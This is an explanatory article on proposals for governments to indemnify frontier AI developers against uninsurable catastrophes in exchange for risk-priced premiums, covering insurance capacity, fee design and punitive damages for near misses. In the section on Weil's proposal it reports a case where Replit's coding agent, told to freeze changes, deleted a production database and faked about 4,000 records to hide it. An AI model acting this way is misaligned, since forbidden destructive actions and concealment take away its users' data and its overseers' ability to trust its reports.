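# Government indemnification of frontier AI developers with risk-priced premiums

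## The losses that private insurance does not cover

Government indemnification of frontier AI developers is a proposal under which a state promises to pay the damages from AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. In exchange, each frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) pays the state a premium that rises with the risk the developer creates.

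The case for every version of the proposal, including the AI Disaster Insurance Program, depends on the claim that above a certain size, nobody can or will pay for the harm except the people who suffered it. The simplest way to check this is to follow one very large loss from payer to payer. Suppose that a flaw in one developer's model spreads through the software of hospitals, banks and power companies, that the damage comes to $200 billion, and that courts hold the developer liable for all of it. The last assumption is generous to the victims, since a real developer would contest both causation and fault. The figure is large but not absurd. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), by a researcher at the AI insurance start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, puts the losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide,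 those from the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at some tens of billions, and those from the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone.

### What the developer could pay

Losses that insurance does not cover fall first on the developer's own assets. If those losses are $200 billion and a court can reach only $50 billion of the company's assets, the victims collect at most $50 billion from it. The other $150 billion does not deter the company, because its owners will never pay it. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could order is called judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

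His reasoning is based on expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $200 million a year for society but only $50 million for the developer, which can never lose more than it owns. A safeguard that costs $60 million a year and halves the probability would save society $100 million a year in expected losses but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would turn it down on purely financial grounds. More generally, if *x* is the developer's spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *L* the loss and *A* the developer's assets, society would want the developer to minimise *x + p(x)·L*, but the developer minimises *x + p(x)·min(L, A)*.

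A negligence rule reduces the problem because a company that took due care owes nothing, so even one with fairly modest assets may find care worth the expense. Shavell also found that judgment-proof companies have too little reason to buy insurance. Full cover at a fair price would cost this developer $200 million a year, four times what it expects to lose without insurance.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which AI companies could survive a sudden judgment of about $20 billion, which he took to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for any one company. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily do so, but that the judgment would plausibly bankrupt smaller start-ups such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue. Anthropic and OpenAI fell in between, since their value lay mostly in intangible assets and employees who could leave,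 though either might raise the money if its investors remained confident. xAI looked safer than its revenue suggested because of Elon Musk's fortune and the company's supercomputer.

Those verdicts used figures from mid-2025, and the one on Anthropic is out of date. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. The November share offering then brought Anthropic about $79.4 billion, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private placement added $26 billion. A $20 billion judgment would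 hurt the company but not bankrupt it.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own offering in June. Whether victims could reach that money is less clear, because a parent company does not ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts. For OpenAI the evidence is thinner and older: Financial Times reporting from 2025, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, put its investor funds at roughly $60 billion.

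A $200 billion loss would be much harder to cover. Anthropic's September cash and November proceeds total about $237 billion, so on paper it could just pay. But The Tech Portal also reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explained that the company can cancel some of these contracts but must pay on others whether or not it uses the computing power. After a $200 billion payout, Anthropic would need its customers and investors to stay even though its model had just caused a disaster. If they left, its suppliers would join the victims as creditors.

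Trout concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main reason AI companies take too little care, and he gave more weight to the race for market share. The 2026 figures support him at his threshold of $20 billion. But that threshold reflects what insurers can bear, not how large a catastrophe might be, and a public indemnity concerns losses well above it.

### What the insurers would add

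Even a developer with as much insurance as Trout thinks the market could ever supply would pay part of a loss itself. It would pay the first part, say $1 billion, which is called the retention or deductible. It would also pay coinsurance, a fixed share of the remaining loss that the policy covers. If the policy covers the next $20 billion with coinsurance of 10 percent, the insurers pay $18 billion and the developer $2 billion. Insurers include these terms because of moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost of an accident. A company that has to pay part of every claim has a reason to keep its safeguards working.

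Insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses, and might recover $12 billion of the $18 billion from it. Reinsurance lets insurers sell larger policies by spreading the loss over more balance sheets, but the victims still receive $18 billion from the policy. The developer's assets provide another $50 billion, which leaves $132 billion of the loss uncompensated.

Insurance may not pay even $18 billion. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion would rule out the power companies' losses in this example. Policies also cap what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue over it, at far less than the total on their cover pages.

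The usual explanation for why insurers do not sell more cover is that they have no loss history. An insurer normally calculates a premium from past claims, then adds its costs and a return on the capital it must hold in reserve. No AI catastrophe has yet produced such claims, and the data that do exist quickly become outdated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, too fast for models that project past losses forward. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, so they cannot price moral hazard or adverse selection (the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance).

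The history of nuclear insurance suggests that missing data would not by itself keep insurers away from AI. Trout argues that every new risk lacks a history, and that nuclear insurers managed without one. Those insurers estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report of the time gave one per 20,000. AI systems are also much cheaper to stress-test than reactors. Still, one good estimate about reactors does not show that insurers could price the risk of a model that gains new abilities every few months.

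Correlation is a harder problem for insurers, because insurance relies on independent losses averaging out. If an insurer holds *n* similar policies, the losses on each have standard deviation σ, and the losses on any two have correlation ρ, then the standard deviation of the average loss is σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 10,000 policies, that is 1 percent of σ if losses are uncorrelated but about 32 percent if the correlation is 0.1, and adding more policies would barely reduce the second figure.

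AI claims look likely to be correlated, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worries about a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI losses could accumulate across separate lines of insurance. An insurer that covered the frontier developers themselves would have only a handful of customers, so its losses would average out little even if they were uncorrelated.

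The remaining constraint is insurers' capital. Trout puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at around $1.1 trillion. A $200 billion loss would consume about 18 percent of it, and the same surplus also backs the country's insurance against hurricanes, house fires and car crashes. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers much less, $32.5 billion, yet Trout recounts that they then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. For the largest AI losses, Trout and colleagues therefore look beyond ordinary insurance to catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer that the developers would own together.

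### The market in late 2026

The cover on sale falls far short of $20 billion. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. It would take 400 such policies to cover the hypothetical loss. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a figure that the people involved disputed. The Wall Street Journal article also quotes George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo insures AI risks, as saying that when the biggest developers try to buy billions of dollars of liability cover, "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his account fits what the developers have done. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money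 to insure itself, and Anthropic used its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as The Decoder reported.

Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither includes nor excludes AI and the insurer never charged for it. Insurers are now preparing to exclude this risk. Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that most US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and few have used it so far. AIG told a state regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately, and Marsh, the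 largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will steer clients away from any that apply the exclusions.

In the registration statement for its share offering, quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such passages defensively. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Still, the warning is consistent with the evidence from brokers, insurers and the price lists.

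Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary business cover. They think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they pool incident data and agree on standards. That would help cover the first few billion dollars of the hypothetical loss.

### Indemnity, cap and immunity

Some $132 billion in losses still has no payer, and the law can deal with it in different ways. Under an indemnity, someone other than the developer pays the damages the developer owes, so the victims are compensated in full. A liability cap limits what the developer owes, and nobody pays the excess. Immunity removes the developer's liability altogether. American internet companies have had partial immunity since 1996 under Section 230, a federal provision that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. It may protect AI companies less, because their own systems help create the content.

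The table applies each rule to the $200 billion loss, with the indemnity and the cap both starting at $20 billion. It leaves out whatever the victims' own insurance would pay.

| Rule | Developer and its insurers pay | State pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, with $50 billion of assets and $18 billion of insurance | $68 billion | nothing | $132 billion |
| Indemnity above $20 billion | $20 billion | $180 billion | nothing |
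| Cap at $20 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $180 billion |
| Immunity | nothing | nothing | $200 billion |

Ordinary liability resembles the cap because bankruptcy limits what the developer pays, although this limit depends on the company's wealth at the time. A state might still rescue the victims without having promised to, and a developer may count on that. The indemnity pays the victims in full, but on its own it leaves the developer with $20 billion at stake, compared with $68 billion under ordinary liability, so the risk-priced premium has to restore the missing incentive.

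No government appears to indemnify AI developers against catastrophe as of December 2026, although a narrow promise in an unpublished contract could easily escape notice. Some industry officials have called for the US government to provide a liability backstop, but Congress has not settled what developers should owe in the first place. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, competing bills are unlikely to advance soon, and people in both government and the industry oppose a liability shield, arguing that exposure to lawsuits makes developers manage their risks.

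## Proposed designs for a public AI indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes the AI Disaster Insurance Program, an indemnity whose fees would depend on experts' estimates of the risk. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster, or an industry the economy depends on, so taxpayers already carry the risk. Under his program, developers would pay for it in advance.

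He considers earlier public programs too crude to copy. The Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability scheme, charged each plant an indemnity fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed multiplier, so an operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

### How the program would work

Any developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute must join the scheme. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. If better methods achieve the same performance with a third of the operations, the factor is 3, and a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶. A threshold based on raw operations would miss models that became powerful through better algorithms.

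A government agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, decides how much harm each of several disaster scenarios would cause. Public and private experts are surveyed on how likely each disaster is within a given period if someone trains a model with a certain amount of compute. Developers must answer too, because they hold much of the relevant information. To encourage honesty, the survey uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted.

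Trout gives no formula for the fee, but the natural one is the sum of the expected losses from all the scenarios. Suppose the agency lists a $200 billion infrastructure failure and a $1 trillion pandemic, and the probabilities from the survey are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a model of a certain size. The fee for training that model would be $200 million plus $100 million, or $300 million. Trout recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, but a fee based on compute alone would repeat the fault he finds in the nuclear fees.

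The government repeats the survey at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, and the fee scale stays fixed until the next one, so developers know the fee for a training run before they commit to it. A developer that skipped the last survey cannot train a new frontier model until it has taken part in another, and one that has answered several in a row might get a small discount. Developers can also learn from the survey questions which risks they must reduce to lower their fees.

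But a fixed scale can become outdated. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can finish doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between yearly surveys. Charging by effective compute would capture some of this growth, but not a new danger that appears without extra compute. Any scenario the agency leaves out also adds nothing to the fee, even if it is likely.

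The program also needs a law specifying who owes damages. Trout's companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argued for making developers strictly and exclusively liable. Strict liability means victims need not prove the developer was at fault, and exclusive liability means they can sue only the developer, not the hospital or bank that used its model. These rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The legal test might depend on the size of the damage, the type of technical failure, and whether the event involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction.

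*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) says that disputes could arise over which incidents qualify and how much cover each level of severity should get. For example, if criminals used a model to attack hospitals that had ignored a security update, the state could owe $200 billion or nothing, depending on whether the statute treats the attack as a failure of the model.

In the same companion paper, Trout proposes capping developers' liability and requiring them to buy private insurance for catastrophes that insurers can bear. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. The AI Disaster Insurance Program would cover the risks that remain uninsurable. But if a developer owes nothing above the cap, the state has no damages to pay on its behalf, so the law would have to give victims a direct claim on the government. Trout also leaves open the loss at which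 the government starts to pay and how long one fee keeps a model covered.

The program would have a sunset clause, which could be an expiry date or a schedule that moves more of the risk to private companies as they become able to manage it. Trout acknowledges that the indemnity is worthless for human extinction, because no government would survive to pay it. The fee's only role for such risks is to deter developers from taking them.

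### Returning the fees to safety research

Trout recommends that the government spend the fees on AI programs in the public interest, including the safety research that developers need to reduce their fees. Left to themselves, developers would fund too little of it, because each benefits from research that its rivals pay for. His solution is quadratic financing, a matching scheme that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. Developers contribute to the projects they like, and the government tops up each project. If *n* developers contribute *c₁* to *cₙ*, the project's total funding *F* is

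*F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

and the government pays the difference between *F* and the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and the others give nothing, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. The formula therefore favors research that many developers find useful.

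In the example with four contributors, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's funding by about $4, so each developer keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only 25 cents to it. That dollar is then worth $1 to the four together, which is the efficient place to stop. The same holds for unequal contributions. Developer *i* stops when another dollar of research is worth *√cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)* to it, and these fractions always add up to 1. If fees match expected harm, research that prevents $100 million of expected harm also saves developers $100 million in fees, so their choices would reflect the public's interest as well as their own.

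This result assumes that the government can afford every top-up and that contributors decide independently. The second assumption is doubtful for a handful of companies that know each other well. Suppose five developers each have a favorite project and $1 million to spend. If each funds only its own project, every project receives $1 million. If they agree to split their money equally among all five, every project receives (5 × √0.2)² = $5 million. The developers spend no more than before, but the government now pays $20 million, even if no developer values the others' projects.

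A single contributor can also cheat by posing as several. For example, it could turn $4 million into $64 million by dividing the money among 16 shell companies. Trout calls for basic defenses against both abuses but expects the projects to need little vetting, and five companies could trade favors without a written agreement. Money spent on research also can't compensate victims, so the state would have to pay most claims from general revenue.

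### Why Trout prefers indemnity to reinsurance

The government could instead sell reinsurance to the companies that insure developers. Trout prefers a direct indemnity because it lets the government influence the incentives of the companies that create the risk, without an insurer in between. If the state charged an insurer $300 million to reinsure one reckless developer, the insurer might spread the cost over all its customers, including the careful ones.

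The indemnity lacks an insurer's inspections and financial stake in preventing the disaster. In his companion paper, Trout describes how nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the operators. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts its own inspections. In one case, after a utility had not acted on its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

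The AI Disaster Insurance Program surveys probabilities at one date and gives nobody the job of checking later that a promised safeguard is still running. An insurer, by contrast, can monitor its customer during the policy and refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. Trout favors a survey because inspections cost more, an agency would struggle to learn what well-resourced developers know, and developers can report how risky their models are without exposing security-sensitive details. These reasons support using a survey to set the fee, but a survey does not provide the later checks.

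Insurers do not always reduce risk. Trout found in 2025 that some had underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-checking. He concluded that the best arrangement would be a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. The law would require developers to buy this cover and bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns to insure itself.

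Even a diligent insurer cares only about losses it has to pay. If its policy covers losses up to $20 billion, it loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $200 billion. It therefore gains from a safeguard that prevents the disaster, but not from one that only stops the damage from spreading beyond $20 billion. A public premium is therefore still useful even where private insurers inspect well.

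On a project page for MATS, a research training program, Trout leaves open whether the government should insure AI companies or reinsure their insurers, and whether it should price the risk in detail or require security measures instead. He warns that a badly designed backstop would simply subsidize AI companies.

### Designs that put private insurers first

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run risk pool, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. The pool would absorb recurring losses that are not catastrophic, whereas the industry layer of the nuclear scheme covers losses from a major accident that exceed a single operator's insurance.

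Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal in Lawfare for shared residual liability is closer to the nuclear version. If a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, all the others must cover the excess in proportion to their own riskiness, which regulators might estimate from compute, model size and AI revenue. In the $200 billion example, the other developers would owe the missing $132 billion, and one with a quarter of their combined risk score would owe $33 billion. This gives developers a strong reason to watch each other, but it could also bankrupt companies that did nothing wrong, and the state would then face the remaining bill.

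*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also takes the Price-Anderson Act as its model but applies it to products that use AI, such as self-driving cars and tools that assess patients' risks. Henson proposes a pricing model and public oversight to compensate victims without halting the technology. Car crashes and medical errors happen often enough to generate claims data, so these risks are easier to price than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

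The fullest recent sketch is the layered coverage tower in the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. They expect private markets to be able, with strain, to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Private insurers would pay first, with added capacity from a mutual owned by the frontier developers and from catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market, partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance. The government would cover losses above these layers and could demand security measures, transparency or premiums in return.

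The state could also share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. No private insurer could produce that information, and it would improve pricing in every layer below. Several of Trout's co-authors work for insurers, so they share his commercial interest in private cover. But their design uses private capital and inspection where available, unlike a direct indemnity.

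CSIS recommends a similar layered backstop, which Congress would prepare now but introduce in stages. CSIS also recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify companies' AI safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The government could require the auditors' reports as a condition of public cover.

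| | AI Disaster Insurance Program | Stetler's three tiers | Henson's nuclear-style scheme | 2026 coverage tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers and their insurers | Makers and users of AI products | Frontier developers and their insurers |
| Is entry compulsory? | Yes, above a compute threshold | Yes, for private insurance | Compulsory in the nuclear model it follows | Left open |
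| How the price is set | Agency values harms, expert survey gives probabilities | Private insurers price the first tier | Henson's own pricing model | Private insurers price the lower layers; the state may charge a premium |
| Who pays first | Private insurers, under the companion paper | Private insurers | Private insurers in the nuclear model | Private insurers |
| Conditions | Taking part in the survey; no collusion | Eligibility criteria that change over time | Public oversight | Possibly security and transparency rules |

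### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would use the courts instead of a public insurer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have become an uninsurable catastrophe, courts add punitive damages to make the developer pay for the risk it took. Courts normally reserve punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss, for malicious or reckless conduct.

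Suppose a developer has one near miss every five years, and one in 200 of these would become a $200 billion catastrophe. The annual chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example. A court would add $200 billion divided by 200, or $1 billion, to the damages for each near miss. The developer would pay $200 million a year on average, which equals the expected loss to society. The $60 million safeguard it previously rejected would now save it $100 million a year if it halved the number of near misses. Most importantly, the developer can pay $1 billion, whereas the catastrophe itself might bankrupt it.

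Trout raises four objections. His legal objection is that this use of punitive damages has no precedent, would change doctrine across all of tort law, and may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. Congress could settle the doctrine by statute, but it could not override the constitutional limit. The AI Disaster Insurance Program would also need a statute.

He also doubts that courts could find enough harms that correlate with catastrophe. Some candidates exist, such as a case Trout and colleagues describe in which Replit's coding agent, told to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. An AI system that disobeys and conceals its actions could do far worse with more power. But a catastrophe might come without any smaller incident before it, in which case courts would never have awarded the damages Weil proposes.

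The Replit case also illustrates Trout's third objection, that courts' estimates would be erratic and would ignore much of the available information. One jury might put the chance that such behavior leads to catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, so the damages would differ a thousandfold. Experts would disagree too, but a survey averages their answers and gives every developer the same price. Courts could combine the two proposals by using the survey's probabilities.

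Trout argues that the signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. A fee charged before training is harder to avoid in court, and the developer can see in advance which risks are expensive.

Weil does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but he seems not to have abandoned the idea. The July 2026 report, which lists both men as authors, notes that limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, while Weil wants to expand them to cover near misses, and that scholars disagree about which would be better for society. The report also accepts a version of his reasoning, suggesting that insuring risks correlated with human extinction may help control extinction risk, which nobody can insure.

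## The premium as a tax on expected harm

Weil's punitive damages and Trout's fee both aim to make a developer pay for harm it could never compensate. Such a charge is a Pigouvian tax, one equal to the harm an activity imposes on others, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920. But a fee can equal the expected harm and still give a developer no reason to reduce that harm.

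### Deriving the fee

As before, society wants the developer to minimise its yearly safety spending *s* plus the expected loss:

*s + p(s)·L*

An indemnified developer bears only its retention *K* and pays the state a fee *F(s)*, so it minimises

*s + F(s) + p(s)·K*

The developer will choose what society would choose if the two expressions differ only by a constant *c*, because adding the same amount at every level of spending does not change which level is cheapest. That gives

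*F(s) = p(s)·(L − K) + c*

Whenever safety spending reduces expected harm by a dollar, the fee and the developer's own expected loss must together fall by a dollar. If *c* is zero, the fee equals the state's expected payout, which is roughly what a private insurer would charge before adding its costs. The derivation assumes that the developer cares only about its average costs and that the state can see how the risk changes with spending, which is by far the harder condition to meet.

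### A worked example

Suppose the same $200 billion loss has a higher annual probability of 1 percent, and safety measures costing $400 million a year would cut that to 0.7 percent. Society's expected loss would fall by $600 million a year, from $2 billion to $1.4 billion, so the measures are worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion of assets would not buy them, because its own expected loss would fall by only $150 million a year, from $500 million to $350 million.

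Suppose the state indemnifies the developer above a retention of $50 billion and charges a fee equal to the probability times the $150 billion it might have to pay. The safety measures reduce the fee from $1.5 billion to $1.05 billion. They also reduce the developer's own expected loss by $150 million, so it gains the full $600 million and buys the measures.

The table compares this fee with some alternatives. The costs are the fee plus the developer's own expected loss, before any spending on safety.

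| Arrangement | Yearly cost without safety measures | Yearly cost with them | Saving | Does the developer spend $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, $50 billion of assets | $500 million | $350 million | $150 million | No |
| Indemnity, flat fee of $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $1.85 billion | $150 million | No |
| Indemnity, flat fee of $3 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.35 billion | $150 million | No |
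| Indemnity, risk-priced fee | $2 billion | $1.4 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| Indemnity, risk-priced fee minus a fixed $1 billion | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million | Yes |

A flat fee of $1.5 billion equals the state's expected payout for a developer without the safety measures, but it removes the $450 million fee saving from adopting them, and doubling the flat fee does not restore that saving. Subtracting a fixed $1 billion from the risk-priced fee leaves the saving unchanged. For a developer deciding how careful to be, the amount the fee falls with greater care therefore matters more than the fee's level. In this example, the fee has to fall by at least $250 million for the developer to spend money on the measures, so a fee that tracks the risk imperfectly might still be good enough.

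The size of the fee matters for a different decision, which is whether to train the model at all. Trout illustrates the distinction with driving, where the number of miles someone drives is their level of activity and how cautiously they drive each mile is their level of care. Suppose a model is worth $1.2 billion a year to everyone who benefits from it. Even with the safety measures, it costs society $1.8 billion a year in safety spending and expected harm, so nobody should train it. The full risk-priced fee stops the developer, but the fixed $1 billion reduction lowers the developer's costs to $800 million a year, so it goes ahead.

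The developer can pay a premium of $1.5 billion a year, even though it could never pay $200 billion after a catastrophe. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, noted that parties can often pay a tax on expected harm when they could not pay for the harm itself.

### Fees based on compute

Trout's sample survey question for setting his compute-based fee is how likely a given disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x". It does not mention who trains the AI or how carefully.

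Shavell analyzed this kind of tax using the example of a shipper that pays tax on the amount of oil its tankers carry. The state does not adjust the tax for crew training, pilot boats or sonar, because checking them is expensive or because the shipper chooses them later. If the shipper also faces no liability, it takes no precautions, since none would lower its tax. But it does ship the right amount of oil, given how dangerous its tankers are.

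Training compute corresponds to the amount of oil. A compute-based fee discourages developers from training larger models, which is useful if larger models are more dangerous and nobody knows how to make them safe. But the fee does not reward a developer for making a model of a given size safer.

The experts in the survey might notice new safeguards and lower their estimates, but most of the resulting fee reduction would go to other companies. Suppose that five developers train models of the same size and each faces the risk in the example. If one of them adopts the safety measures, the average probability falls from 1 percent to 0.94 percent, and every developer's fee falls by $90 million. The developer that spent $400 million on the measures gets back $240 million, made up of the $90 million fee reduction and $150 million from its own smaller expected loss. Its four rivals save a total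 of $360 million without adopting the measures.

A uniform rate also affects which companies grow. Shavell showed that when companies differ in how dangerous they are, the best single tax rate equals their average expected harm per unit of activity. Suppose a careful developer's model creates $1 billion of expected harm a year and a reckless rival's equally large model creates $3 billion. Under a uniform rate both pay $2 billion, so the careful developer trains too little and the reckless one too much.

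The remedy is to ask, separately for each developer, how likely the disaster is if it trains a model of a given size with given safeguards. This restores the $450 million saving. Trout's proposal is compatible with this, because he mentions an "individualized" fee. But he uses the word when he suggests excluding a developer's own answer from the calculation of its fee, so the fees might differ only in whose answers they exclude.

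Even a firm-specific fee would adjust late. If the agency updates it once a year, a developer that adopts the safety measures just after an update spends $400 million in the first year and saves only $150 million. It gains $200 million in each later year, so it doesn't recover its first-year loss until the third year.

### Charging twice for the same harm

Liability already provides part of the incentive, so the fee should provide only the rest. Suppose the state charged for the whole $200 billion while the developer still bore its $50 billion retention. The safety measures would then save the developer $750 million a year but be worth only $600 million to society, so the developer would buy them even if they cost $700 million. Without them, it would face $2.5 billion a year in fees and expected liability for $2 billion of expected harm, and it might abandon a model worth building.

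Shavell proved that liability should apply in full and that the tax should equal only the expected harm that liability leaves uncorrected. He gives liability priority because it requires less information. A court awarding damages only has to measure the harm from an accident that has happened, while a state setting a tax must estimate the probability of one that has not. This is a good argument for a high retention. In the example, the $50 billion retention provides $150 million of the $600 million incentive without any official estimate of the risk. A $20 billion retention would provide $60 million and leave the other $540 million to the fee.

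His model covers companies that escape lawsuits, as an AI developer might. Suppose victims could prove only half the time that the developer caused the catastrophe. The developer's own expected loss without the safety measures would fall from $500 million to $250 million, so the premium would have to rise from $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion to make up the difference. But the state pays only the damages courts award, so its expected payout would fall to $750 million. If it set the premium at that amount, the safety measures would save the developer just $300 million a year, too little for it to buy them. A premium that covers the state's expected payout can therefore be much too low to make developers careful.

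Customers may also give developers some incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI company that can charge more for a safer model because the businesses using it bear some of the costs when it fails. Fines and subsidies both increase safety investment in this model, but fines reduce profits and might slow adoption, while subsidies increase profits but cost public money. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, however, and many victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

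### Putting a price on deaths

To calculate the fee, the state must put a dollar value on deaths, which would be much of the harm in a pandemic. The US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, according to Stanford GSB (2026). At that value, the $200 billion loss is equivalent to 20,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed one million Americans would cost $10 trillion, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year would add $1 billion to the annual expected harm.

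*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same value to calculate what society should pay for protection. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual U.S. output per head of around $86,000. If the risk is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the coronavirus pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

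Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Jones does not specify who would do the spending, and suggests that each national government could do it for its own citizens. A risk-priced fee would make developers pay instead, but the government would still have to decide whose deaths to count. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a fee that counted only American deaths would leave out most of the harm from a global pandemic.

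### Charging for extinction

An insurer that charged only for the claims it expected to pay would charge nothing for the risk of human extinction, because no one would be left to file a claim. A premium set as a tax on expected harm would still give developers a reason to reduce that risk, for example if doing so lowered their premium by $1 billion.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a similar idea before Trout. Writing as So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, he argued that in a saner world AI companies would have to buy "apocalypse insurance" at prices that made reckless behavior unaffordable. The companies would pay, in advance, everyone whose life they put at risk. Soares did not expect anyone to adopt the idea, and he favored a global shutdown of AI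 development enforced by governments.

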